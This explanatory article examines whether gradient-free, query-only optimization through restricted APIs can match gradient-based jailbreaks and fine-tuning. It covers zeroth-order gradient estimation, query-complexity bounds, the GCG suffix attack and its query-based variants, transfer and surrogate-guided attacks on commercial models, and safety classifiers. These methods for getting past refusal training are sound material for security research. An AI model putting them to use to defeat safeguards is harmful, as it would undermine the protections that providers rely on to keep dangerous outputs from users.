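# Can query-only optimization reproduce gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning through restricted model APIs?

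## What can a user see and change through a model API?

Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' servers. Customers use these models through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends text over the internet, and the provider runs the model on it and sends text back. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, inspect and retrain them.

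The difference matters for safety because someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can compute gradients. Gradients are the standard tool for finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards and for training those safeguards away. An API user can't compute gradients but can query the model as often as money and the provider allow, and learn from each answer. How well this replaces gradients depends first on what the API returns for each query.

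### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits *u* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words, in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next word.

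A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At ordinary temperatures the same request can return different answers, so anyone measuring a model through its API has to account for noise.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A model uses its weights to compute output logits from input tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and loading it at its original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025).

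Training sets these numbers by reducing a loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. For language models, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the true next token is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that".

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats the computation on more text.

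The computation starts at the output. The slope for each logit is its token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. If "all" is the correct word, the slopes are −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the rest. Backpropagation then uses the weights to carry these slopes back through the network layer by layer. An API user who saw all four probabilities could easily calculate the logit slopes, but could not continue without the weights.

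### The levels of access

Here is what one query about the next word would return at each level of access, in order from most to least:

| Access | What the user gets after "So long and thanks for" |
|---|---|
| Full weights | Everything the model computes, and gradients |
| Log-probabilities for all tokens | all −0.82, the −1.11, your −1.90, that −2.53 |
| Log-probabilities for the top few (here two) | all −0.82, the −1.11 |
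| Text only | "all", or on another try "the" |
| A single flag | "allowed" |

Suppose a user is searching for an input that makes the model more likely to give a particular reply. If the API returns log-probabilities for all tokens, the user can see how much each change to the input raises or lowers the probability of the reply's first token. Logits would add little, since they differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that is the same for every token.

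If the API returns log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, this works as long as the wanted token is among them. Otherwise, the user learns only that the token ranks below the cutoff. The cutoff varies by provider, as *Diff Mining* (2026) notes, and some providers return no log-probabilities at all, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). The level above, access to the complete set of logits, is mostly theoretical for commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported no known production API that offered it.

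A user who sees only text can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same request n times and counting how often the token appears. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the token's true probability. Estimating the 0.44 for "all" to within about one percentage point takes about 2,500 queries, whereas an API that returns log-probabilities gives the figure in one. A token with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear in 2,500 replies. The last level, a bare flag, gives at most one bit per query.

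*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas et al., 2018) compared similar levels of access to image classifiers. The attacks made tiny changes to a photograph so that the classifier would give it a label of the attacker's choosing, and each image sent counted as one query. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned probabilities for all its classes (99.2% success), 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability (93.6%), and about 2.7 million when it returned only the label (90%). Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries by more than 200 but lowered the success rate by only about nine percentage points. These figures are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a language model would need, because pixels vary almost continuously and words do not.

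Terms for levels of model access are not settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reserve "black-box" for querying a model and seeing its outputs, and class log-probabilities as "grey-box". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also count access to logits as black-box, and have a separate "generation only" setting for attackers who see only text. A claim about "black-box attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outputs the attacker saw. "White-box" usually means having the weights, though Charnock and colleagues also discuss arrangements in which an outside evaluator computes with gradients on the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

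### Changing the input and changing the weights

People use gradients on language models for two different jobs. Write θ for the weights, x for the input and y for the reply that someone wants. The loss is −log p(y | x, θ), and it can come down in two ways:

- Hold θ fixed and search for a better x. Attacks on a model's safeguards work like this, and so does prompt tuning, the search for an input that makes a model do some ordinary task well.
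- Hold the examples (x, y) fixed and adjust θ. This is fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks use the same loss and share most of the calculation. Fine-tuning needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while an attack needs it with respect to the input.

Using gradients to optimize text is awkward even with full access to the model. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust those numbers. The adjusted list usually matches no real token, so the method has to replace it with one that does, which may undo the improvement. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable for reasons like this, and generally recommend methods that work on text directly. Some forms of prompt tuning avoid the replacement by keeping the adjusted numbers,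 but a text-only API doesn't accept them as input.

An API user is in a very different position when attacking a model than when fine-tuning it. In an attack, the user controls the input completely and can test one candidate with each query. The user lacks only the gradient, which would show how to improve the input. Zeroth-order optimization tries to substitute for the gradient using only measured values of the objective.

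The user cannot change the weights directly. A prompt full of worked examples can teach a model a new task, but Jurafsky and Martin stress that this changes only the context and the model's internal activations. The weights stay the same however many queries the user sends, unless the provider chooses to train on the traffic. "Fine-tuning by queries" can therefore only be indirect. The user might find an input that produces the behaviour that fine-tuning would have produced, and send it with every request. Or the user might collect enough answers to train a copy on other hardware, or get the provider to change the weights.

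Many providers sell that last option as hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs gradient descent on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights, and the customer queries the changed model. OpenAI's API already let customers train on their own datasets when it launched in 2020.

Hosted fine-tuning does not fit on the ladder above, because the ladder ranks what a user can see, and permission to change a model is separate from permission to look inside it. A provider can offer fine-tuning and return only text, or return log-probabilities and refuse all fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues list fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom loss function under white-box access. That is reasonable for grading how much access an evaluator gets, but it hides the difference between the two permissions.

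### Refusals, jailbreaks and safety classifiers

Refusal training changes a model's weights. After the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers train it on pairs of replies, one marked accepted and the other rejected. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone asks how to embezzle money. The accepted reply declines and points out that this is a felony, while the rejected reply starts to explain how. Training makes the accepted kind of reply more probable and the rejected kind less probable. The model still computes a probability for every token, including those that would begin a harmful answer, so it has a strong tendency to refuse but could still, in principle, give the harmful answer. More training or an unusual input can weaken this tendency.

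A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in some field, because once one person finds one, many others can use it. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attack works within a stated budget, and the rate means little without that budget.

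Safety classifiers are separate models that read the traffic and block what looks harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage system from Anthropic. A detector that uses very little compute screens every exchange by reading the main model's internal activations. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which uses more compute and decides whether to refuse. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only escalates. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system without finding one jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. The paper also states that no defence is perfectly robust.

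Classifiers of this kind protect a model only while the provider runs them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

### The case for keeping weights on the server

OpenAI gave three reasons in 2020 for offering its models through an API instead of publishing them. Selling access would pay for research, and the models were too large for most people to run. The third reason, and the only one about safety, was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, while with a published model "access cannot be adjusted".

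OpenAI (2024) later expanded on the third reason in a comment to a US government agency. It wrote that serving models through an API had let it find and reduce risks after launch. Its example was work with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-4 and an older model. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI would not have seen their activity.

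When OpenAI did publish two models the following year, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Before release, OpenAI had itself fine-tuned the larger model for harm, as an attacker might, and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argued in July 2026 that open weights are hard to put guardrails on, hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. He added that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on them.

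The stated safety case therefore relies on revocation, patching and monitoring, all of which a provider does once it has noticed a problem. The statements do not claim that an API user will be unable to find a jailbreak, and the only attack they describe that needs the weights is fine-tuning.

The opposing view is that closed access makes people feel safer than they are. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by early August, including OpenAI, argues that closed models are "not inherently safe" because thieves can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that many independent researchers with full access will find and fix more weaknesses than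 one company can. Amodei doubts that this holds in general, and expects biology in particular to favour attackers. Neither side offers measurements on that point.

There is better evidence for the narrower worry that limited access also limits outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes for less than a week, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. Reassuring results can also come from weak tests. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were research defences, not a provider's full system with account bans and monitoring, but the result is a good reason to ask how hard testers tried to break a model before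 believing that it is safe behind its API.

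## How does optimization work without gradients, and how many queries does it need?

Without gradients, a user can still find out which changes to an input help by trying them and comparing the results. Engineers did this long before neural networks, using experiments and simulations that gave them a value but no gradient. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, mentions a finite-difference procedure from 1952 and direct-search methods from the 1960s. Until about 2011, researchers mostly compared such methods by counting measurements in experiments. They had no theorem on how the number of measurements needed grows with the number of variables, and that growth largely determines what an API user loses by not having gradients.

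The input x is a list of d adjustable numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph. The user calculates a loss, f(x), from the model's answer and wants to lower it. Searches over tokens need adapted methods, but the arithmetic is easiest to see with images.

### Estimating a gradient from two queries

The obvious way to estimate the gradient of f is to raise each of the d input values a little, one at a time, and record how f changes. This takes d + 1 queries, including one for the unchanged input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528, and estimating a single gradient takes 150,529 queries.

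The alternative is to change all the numbers at once, at random. Draw a direction u, whose d entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Choose a small step size μ, query the model at x and at x + μu, and compute

ĝ = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u.

The fraction is the slope of f along u, so ĝ points the same way as u if f rises along u and the opposite way if f falls.

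On average, ĝ equals the true gradient g. For small μ, the slope along u is close to g(1)u(1) + … + g(d)u(d), so the first entry of ĝ is close to that sum multiplied by u(1). The entries of u are independent with mean zero, so the product of any two different entries, such as u(2)u(1), averages to zero. The square u(1)² averages to one, so the first entry of ĝ averages to g(1). The same holds for every other entry.

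Here is an example in two dimensions, with a true gradient of (3, 4):

- The direction (0.5, −1.2) has a slope of 1.5 − 4.8 = −3.3, which gives the estimate (−1.65, 3.96).
- The direction (1.0, 0.3) has a slope of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, which gives the estimate (4.2, 1.26).

Neither estimate is very good, but their average, about (1.28, 2.61), points in nearly the right direction. Even with a single estimate, a small enough step against it lowers f unless the slope is zero, because the estimate's dot product with the true gradient is the slope squared, which can't be negative.

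With a larger step size μ, the estimate averages to the gradient of a smoothed function, the mean of f over random points around x. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* gives the gap between the two functions as at most μ²Ld/2, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A smaller μ reduces this bound but amplifies noise, because the formula divides any error in the answers by μ. With μ = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in one score becomes an error of 10 in the slope.

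Some defences rely on this. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses what happens when each answer comes at random from one of two nearly identical functions. The small difference between them, divided by μ, enters the gradient estimate as noise. But this noise averages to zero, so an attacker who can make more queries can average it out and recover a mixture of the two gradients.

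### How accurate is an estimate?

In high dimensions, a single estimate is almost entirely noise. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, the average squared length of ĝ is |g|² times the average of u(1)² · (u(1)² + … + u(d)²). The fourth power of a standard normal random number averages to 3, and each of the other d − 1 terms averages to 1, so the average squared length is (d + 2)|g|². For the photograph, a typical estimate is nearly 400 times as long as the gradient.

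Averaging n independent estimates reduces the noise but leaves the part along the gradient unchanged. The average squared length becomes |g|²(n + d + 1)/n. The share of it that lies along the gradient, which is roughly the expected squared cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient, is

squared alignment ≈ n / (n + d + 1).

A squared alignment of 1% on the photograph therefore takes 150,529/99, or about 1,500 directions, each requiring one query, plus one query for x itself. The corresponding angle is 84 degrees, only slightly better than a right angle. Reaching 50% takes about 150,000 directions. When there are many directions, choosing them at right angles to each other improves the alignment. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the expected squared alignment is then exactly n/d, so d directions recover the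 whole gradient.

For smooth functions, Cheng and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from one step is proportional to the squared alignment. A step with a squared alignment of 1% therefore guarantees a hundredth of the improvement of a true gradient step. A hundred such steps take about 150,000 queries, as many as measuring one gradient in full. Guaranteeing the progress of one gradient step thus takes about d queries, whether the user takes many rough steps or a few accurate ones. Rough steps have the practical advantage that the user can stop as soon as the input works.

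### Evolution strategies, random search and comparisons

An evolution strategy works with a whole batch of random changes:

1. Make many random changes to the current x and query the model on each result.
2. Average the changes, weighting each by its score.
3. Move x in the resulting direction and repeat.

With normally distributed changes, this is another form of the estimator from above. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) gives three versions that all average to the gradient of the smoothed function. One weights each u by f(x + μu) alone, one subtracts f(x) first, and one uses the mirrored pair x + μu and x − μu. The versions differ in how noisy they are. If f is around 5 and a small step changes it by 0.01, then without the subtraction every random direction gets a weight of about 5, and the informative 0.01 change is hard to detect. Evolution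 strategies can also adjust a model's weights if the person running them has those weights.

The simplest form of random search doesn't estimate a slope at all:

1. Make one random change to x and query the model.
2. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat.

Random search uses only the order of the scores, so it works equally well with probabilities, log-probabilities or any other scale that preserves the order. Cheng and colleagues note that such methods often need more queries because they ignore how much each change helped. The name "random search" is ambiguous, since *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) uses "Nesterov random search" for a method that does estimate slopes.

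Comparison-based search suits a user who can learn only which of two inputs is better. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, give an algorithm with these steps:

1. Pick one of the d numbers at random.
2. Find a range of values for it that contains the lowest point of f.
3. Halve the range again and again by comparing points inside it.
4. If the answers are noisy, repeat each comparison until the result is clear.
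5. Fix the number at the best value found and pick another one.

An optician who asks "better or worse?" while changing lenses is collecting the same kind of data.

### The factor d in the worst case

All these methods seem to need about d times as many queries as a gradient method needs gradients. Mathematicians have proved that, in several standard settings, no method can avoid this factor of d for the hardest functions. Most of the theorems are about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. The table shows how many queries it takes to get within ε of the minimum, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

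| What the user can observe | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values of a smooth function (moderate accuracy) | d/√ε | 1/√ε |
| Exact values of a function that may have kinks | d · min(d, 1/ε²) | min(d, 1/ε²) |
| Pairs of values with the same noise | d/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Single values with fresh noise | d²/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Values or comparisons with fresh noise, for a smooth function that curves upward everywhere | at least d/ε² | 1/ε |

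*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) is the source for the two middle rows on noise. It covers functions whose value depends on a random sample, such as the loss on a randomly chosen training example. If each iteration evaluates the same sample at two points, much of the noise cancels in the difference, and the best possible method needs about d times as many iterations as one that uses gradients. Measuring m directions per iteration reduces the factor to d/m. If every evaluation uses a new sample, the noise doesn't cancel and the factor can rise to d². An API that always returns the same log-probabilities for the same input is like the same-sample case, while one that returns a freshly sampled reply each time is closer to the new-sample case.

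Jamieson and colleagues also assumed fresh noise in every answer, but studied functions that are smooth and curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They proved that the worst-case error after T queries is at least roughly √(d/T), while methods with noisy gradients reach an error proportional to 1/T. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many queries without gradients, compared with ten times as many with them.

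Optimization with yes-or-no comparisons converges at the same rate in T as optimization with noisy values. This holds when comparisons become less reliable as the two values get closer, as they do if each value has normally distributed noise. Comparisons may still need more queries, because the rate ignores constants and the algorithm's guaranteed error is up to d times the lower bound. According to the paper, its results also shouldn't be compared with those for pairs of values that share the same noise.

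The case of exact answers took much longer to settle. An exact value can depend on all d coordinates and has unlimited digits, so a method might conceivably extract far more than one coordinate's worth of information from it. From 1996 on, the best known algorithm for functions with kinks needed about d² values, while the best known lower bound was only about d.

*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) closes this gap for deterministic methods by proving that, without gradients, they need at least on the order of d²/log d exact function values to reach an accuracy of about 1/√d. Gradient-based methods need about d queries. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified the lower bound.

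That left randomized methods, which include the two-point estimator. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that randomness doesn't help much either. Its hard function is the largest of k linear functions with random, hidden slopes. A good solution has to point against the sum of those slopes. The squared length of the sum is about k, but T queries reveal only about T · log(k)/d of it, so finding the right direction takes about dk/log k queries.

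*Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the factor d in the lower bound for smooth functions applies to randomized methods too. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for deterministic methods. Its upper bound amounts to d + 1 function values for each step of an accelerated gradient method, so measuring the gradient one coordinate at a time is close to optimal in the worst case.

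The lower bounds are weak evidence that a particular model is safe from query-only attacks. They show that each class contains some hard function, and the proofs construct such functions to have no pattern that a search could exploit. An attacker also rarely needs to reach the minimum loss, because a wrong label or a forbidden reply is enough.

### What early attacks on image classifiers needed

In practice, an attack can need far fewer queries than the worst case. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a classifier that takes photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, so d was 268,203. Measuring the slope for every pixel value with mirrored pairs would have taken 536,406 queries for one gradient. With all the scores visible, their whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of that number. Earlier query-based methods had needed on the order of millions of queries for attacks of this kind.

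The attack used an evolution strategy with mirrored pairs. After each gradient estimate, it moved every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the estimated direction. It then reversed any part of the change that exceeded a preset limit, so the photograph still looked the same to a person.

This doesn't work when only the top label and its score are visible, because the wanted label is usually not at the top, so its score is hidden. The attack therefore started from a picture of the wanted class and gradually blended in the original photograph, while keeping the wanted label on top and raising its score. Ilyas and colleagues used the same approach on Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned scores for only some labels, and got it to label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

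The label-only attack received no scores, so it used a batch of queries to estimate each one, changing the image slightly at random and counting how often the model still returned the target label. Its median query count was 54 times that of the top-score attack, which is close to the number of queries used for each estimate. The extra queries may therefore be due more to this estimation method than to having only labels.

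Later work supports that reading. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that work on the boundary between two labels, where a tiny random change either flips the label or doesn't. The attacker records +1 or −1 instead of a slope and averages the directions as before. With n perpendicular directions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is c√(n/d), where c lies between 0.64 and 1. Exact slopes would give about √(n/d), so a label on the boundary is nearly as informative about direction as a score, much as the theory of comparisons would suggest.

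The attacker needs additional queries to return to the boundary after each step. Even so, Li and colleagues report that the strongest earlier attack of this type outperformed the 2018 label-only attack by a wide margin.

### Why real problems can be much cheaper

The simplest explanation for such savings is that few directions matter. Suppose f depends on only 100 of the photograph's 150,528 numbers. Random changes to the others have no effect on f, so the search makes progress exactly as it would in 100 dimensions, even though the user doesn't know which 100 they are.

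Most real functions depend at least slightly on everything, but the idea carries over. Noise in an estimate does harm by pushing x up the steep sides of the bowl, and in a nearly flat direction it does little. For a quadratic bowl, one can work out the average effect of a step along a single random direction. Its guaranteed progress is smaller than that of a true gradient step by a factor of at most r + 2, where

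r = (sum of the curvatures in d perpendicular directions) / (largest curvature).

This r is one definition of effective dimension. If the curvature is the same in every direction, then r = d and the factor is d + 2, as in the calculation of the estimate's squared length. But if ten directions have curvature 1 and the remaining 150,518 have curvature 0.0001, then r is only about 25. The step size has to suit the steep directions, but there is no need to identify them.

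It is uncertain how far this explains results on neural networks. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* offers effective dimension only as a hypothesis for why people can fine-tune language models with billions of weights without computing gradients.

A user who knows something about the problem can also restrict the search. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar gradients, so Li and colleagues searched over smooth, coarse changes instead of changing each pixel separately. This used one-sixteenth as many dimensions but still captured half the gradient's length. By their formula, this quadruples the squared alignment, since 16 × 0.5² = 4. The expected cosine from 100 queries on a 224 by 224 photograph should therefore rise from about 0.02 to 0.04, and they report about 0.06. The same number of random directions would have gained nothing, because they would have captured correspondingly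 less of the gradient. A restricted search can miss the best solution if it lies outside the chosen directions, but an attacker may be satisfied with a worse one.

Sparsity can reduce the number of queries in a similar way. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (2024) develops an estimator that looks for the few large entries in a gradient instead of measuring all d. The solution may also be sparse, differing from the starting point in only a few coordinates or, more precisely, by a small sum of absolute changes. Dorn and colleagues show that for smooth functions the factor d then falls to about √d, which for the photograph is 388 instead of 150,528. This reduction requires a method designed for such solutions.

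For smooth functions, the bound on the number of queries also depends on the distance from the starting point to a solution. It is proportional to that distance for accelerated methods and to its square for the basic method, so starting half as far away cuts the bound to a half or a quarter, respectively. Starting the 2018 attack from an image of the target class also made that class's score visible to the attacker.

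Finally, the user may already have a rough idea of the gradient's direction. Say that this guess has a squared cosine of D with the true gradient, and that the user also measures n random directions perpendicular to it. Cheng and colleagues show that the expected squared alignment is

D + (1 − D) · n/(d − 1).

A guess with a cosine of 0.1 has D = 0.01. On the photograph, one query along it is about as useful as 1,500 queries in random directions. If the guess is useless, the user loses one query per step. The guess can be the previous step's estimate or the gradient of a surrogate model, which the user owns and can differentiate. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) combined a surrogate's gradient with queries to the target in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. Their attacks on image classifiers needed far fewer queries than methods that used queries alone,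 and succeeded more often.

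## Does losing the gradient weaken the search for adversarial inputs?

The 2018 attacks on image classifiers changed each pixel by a tiny amount. A prompt can't be changed this way, because even the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, also has to edit whole tokens, and the gradient helps it less than one would expect from its name.

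### How GCG works

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023. It attaches a short string of tokens, the adversarial suffix, to a request the model would normally refuse. In the notation used earlier, the request and suffix form the input x, and y is the opening of a reply that complies. GCG searches for the suffix that gives the lowest loss, −log p(y | x, θ). It targets only the opening because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

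Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix. This gives a predicted change in the loss for every possible swap. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 predictions from one calculation.
2. At each position, shortlist the few hundred tokens with the best predictions.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, and run the model on each to measure the actual loss.
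4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

Nasr and colleagues note that a standard run takes 500 steps, so it computes 500 gradients and 256,000 losses. Computing each loss requires a forward pass, which runs the model from input to output.

GCG needs the model's weights only to make the shortlist, so an API user who can measure the loss needs a substitute for that step but can do the rest by sending queries. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) based their attacks on this observation in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*.

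### Why a gradient says little about a swap

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and swapping a token is a large one. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of its replacement and g the gradient at e, the predicted loss is

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + g · (e′ − e).

This approximation is accurate when e′ is very close to e, but the embeddings of two different tokens usually aren't that close. Suppose the loss on the straight line between them is 2 − t + 3t², where t = 0 is the old token and t = 1 the new one. The slope at the old token is −1, so the estimated loss after the swap is 1, down from 2, but the actual loss is 4. GCG gets the actual loss only by running the model with the new token.

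*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another weakness. The predicted change is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the jump as well as its direction. If the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), a jump of (3, 6) scores 3 and a jump of (2, 0.5) scores 2. GCG therefore prefers the first, although it goes mostly sideways and is more than three times as long. *TAO-Attack* considers direction first and then length, which raised success rates and reduced the number of steps.

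GCG should tolerate an inaccurate gradient because it measures the loss of each candidate before accepting it. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. To save computing time, they replaced the exact gradient with a rough estimate, a linear function of the model's internal activations. They tried it in GCG and in an attack that adjusts the embeddings directly in ten small steps. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

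| Model | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, estimated gradient | Embedding attack, exact gradient | Embedding attack, estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

GCG did about equally well with either gradient, while the embedding attack lost most of its success. The embedding attack changes its input continuously, so it benefits more from an exact gradient. It also follows each gradient without testing alternatives, so errors can build up from step to step. An API user can't run either version, but the results suggest that someone attacking through text may not need a good gradient.

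### Searching with no gradient at all

Hayase and colleagues attacked Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model, without using any gradients. They tried to make it produce particular harmful strings word for word, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak, where any harmful answer counts. When they adapted AutoDAN, a successful jailbreak method, to this task, it got the model to produce at most one of the 574 strings.

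They first improved GCG's search. The original spreads its candidates over all the positions in the suffix. The improved version tries one swap at each position, then concentrates on the position where the loss fell the most. Counting each measurement of the loss as one query, they found that:

- With gradients, the improved version needed about half as many queries as the original GCG to reach the same success rate.
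- Without gradients, drawing its swaps at random, it needed about 30% fewer than the original.

The version without gradients beat the original in the second result only because it searched better, so that result doesn't show that gradients are useless. A fair comparison is between the two improved versions, where losing the gradient raised the number of queries by about 40% (0.7/0.5 = 1.4).

That is still a small penalty. The shortlist contains roughly one token in a hundred, so if it contained all the useful swaps, a random search would need about a hundred times as many tries to find one. The penalty is smaller than that, so many useful swaps must be ones the gradient doesn't rank highly. It is also far below the worst-case factor d from the previous section, which would be in the tens of thousands if d counted all the numbers in the suffix's embeddings. GCG never gets the full benefit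 of its gradients, because it measures 512 losses for each gradient it computes.

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with unusually strong refusal training. An attack succeeded if the model produced the intended opening word for word. After 1,000 steps the success rates were:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original GCG | 56% |
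| Improved GCG without gradients | 78% |
| Improved GCG with gradients | 94% |

The gradient therefore added 16 percentage points to the success rate. One of the other improvements, an opening that better matched how Llama-2 formats its replies, raised the original attack's success rate by 20 points on its own. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that gradients are "only moderately useful" for attacks of this kind.

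Both tests used small open-weight models from 2023, and the researchers could read the exact losses directly. An API user often needs several requests to work out one loss, and may not be able to at all, so these results are close to a best case for attacks without gradients.

### Starting points and target length

The choice of starting point can matter much more than the gradient. Hayase and colleagues attacked a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API, again trying to make it output each of the 574 strings exactly. They chose each starting input to suit its target string, and 28% of these inputs produced the target before any search. When they started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings.

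The attack's success also depended on the length of the target. With a 20-token input, it succeeded on 97.9% of target strings of 20 tokens or fewer, but the success rate dropped sharply for longer ones. Hayase and colleagues offer two possible explanations: the starting point becomes much weaker when the target doesn't fit into the input, and a short input may have too few adjustable tokens to determine a long output. When they doubled the input to 40 tokens and also doubled the budget, the attack succeeded on all 39 of the longer strings on which it had failed.

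Attacks on image classifiers depend much less on luck than text attacks do. According to Hayase and colleagues, the initial change to the image barely affects whether they succeed, and rerunning them with a different random seed usually changes the success rate by only a few percentage points. They see the contrast as a sign that text attacks are still weak, with or without access to the weights. A search that depends so heavily on where it starts is probably getting stuck, and the gradient where it gets stuck may not help it escape.

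### Borrowing a gradient from another model

As with image classifiers, an attacker can use the gradient of a surrogate model in place of the target's. In the simplest version, a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes the input entirely on the surrogate and then sends it to the target.

Zou and colleagues showed that attacks prepared on one model can work well on others. Hayase and colleagues report that suffixes prepared on Vicuna models succeeded on 46% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% of requests to Google's Bard, but on only 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that an attack might carry over because language models tend to have similar architectures and learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and because developers often train open models on the outputs of proprietary ones.

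Transfer fails when the attacker wants one particular output. Hayase and colleagues prepared attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and tried them on the 7-billion-parameter version. None produced its target string.

In surrogate guidance, the surrogate proposes or filters candidate swaps, and the attacker uses the target's answers to choose which one to keep. With the larger Vicuna as the surrogate, this method made the smaller one produce 38.8% of the strings. With an identical copy of the target as the surrogate, which amounts to having the target's weights, it produced 79.1%. Combining queries with a surrogate therefore achieved about half of what full access did, in a case where transfer alone produced none of the strings.

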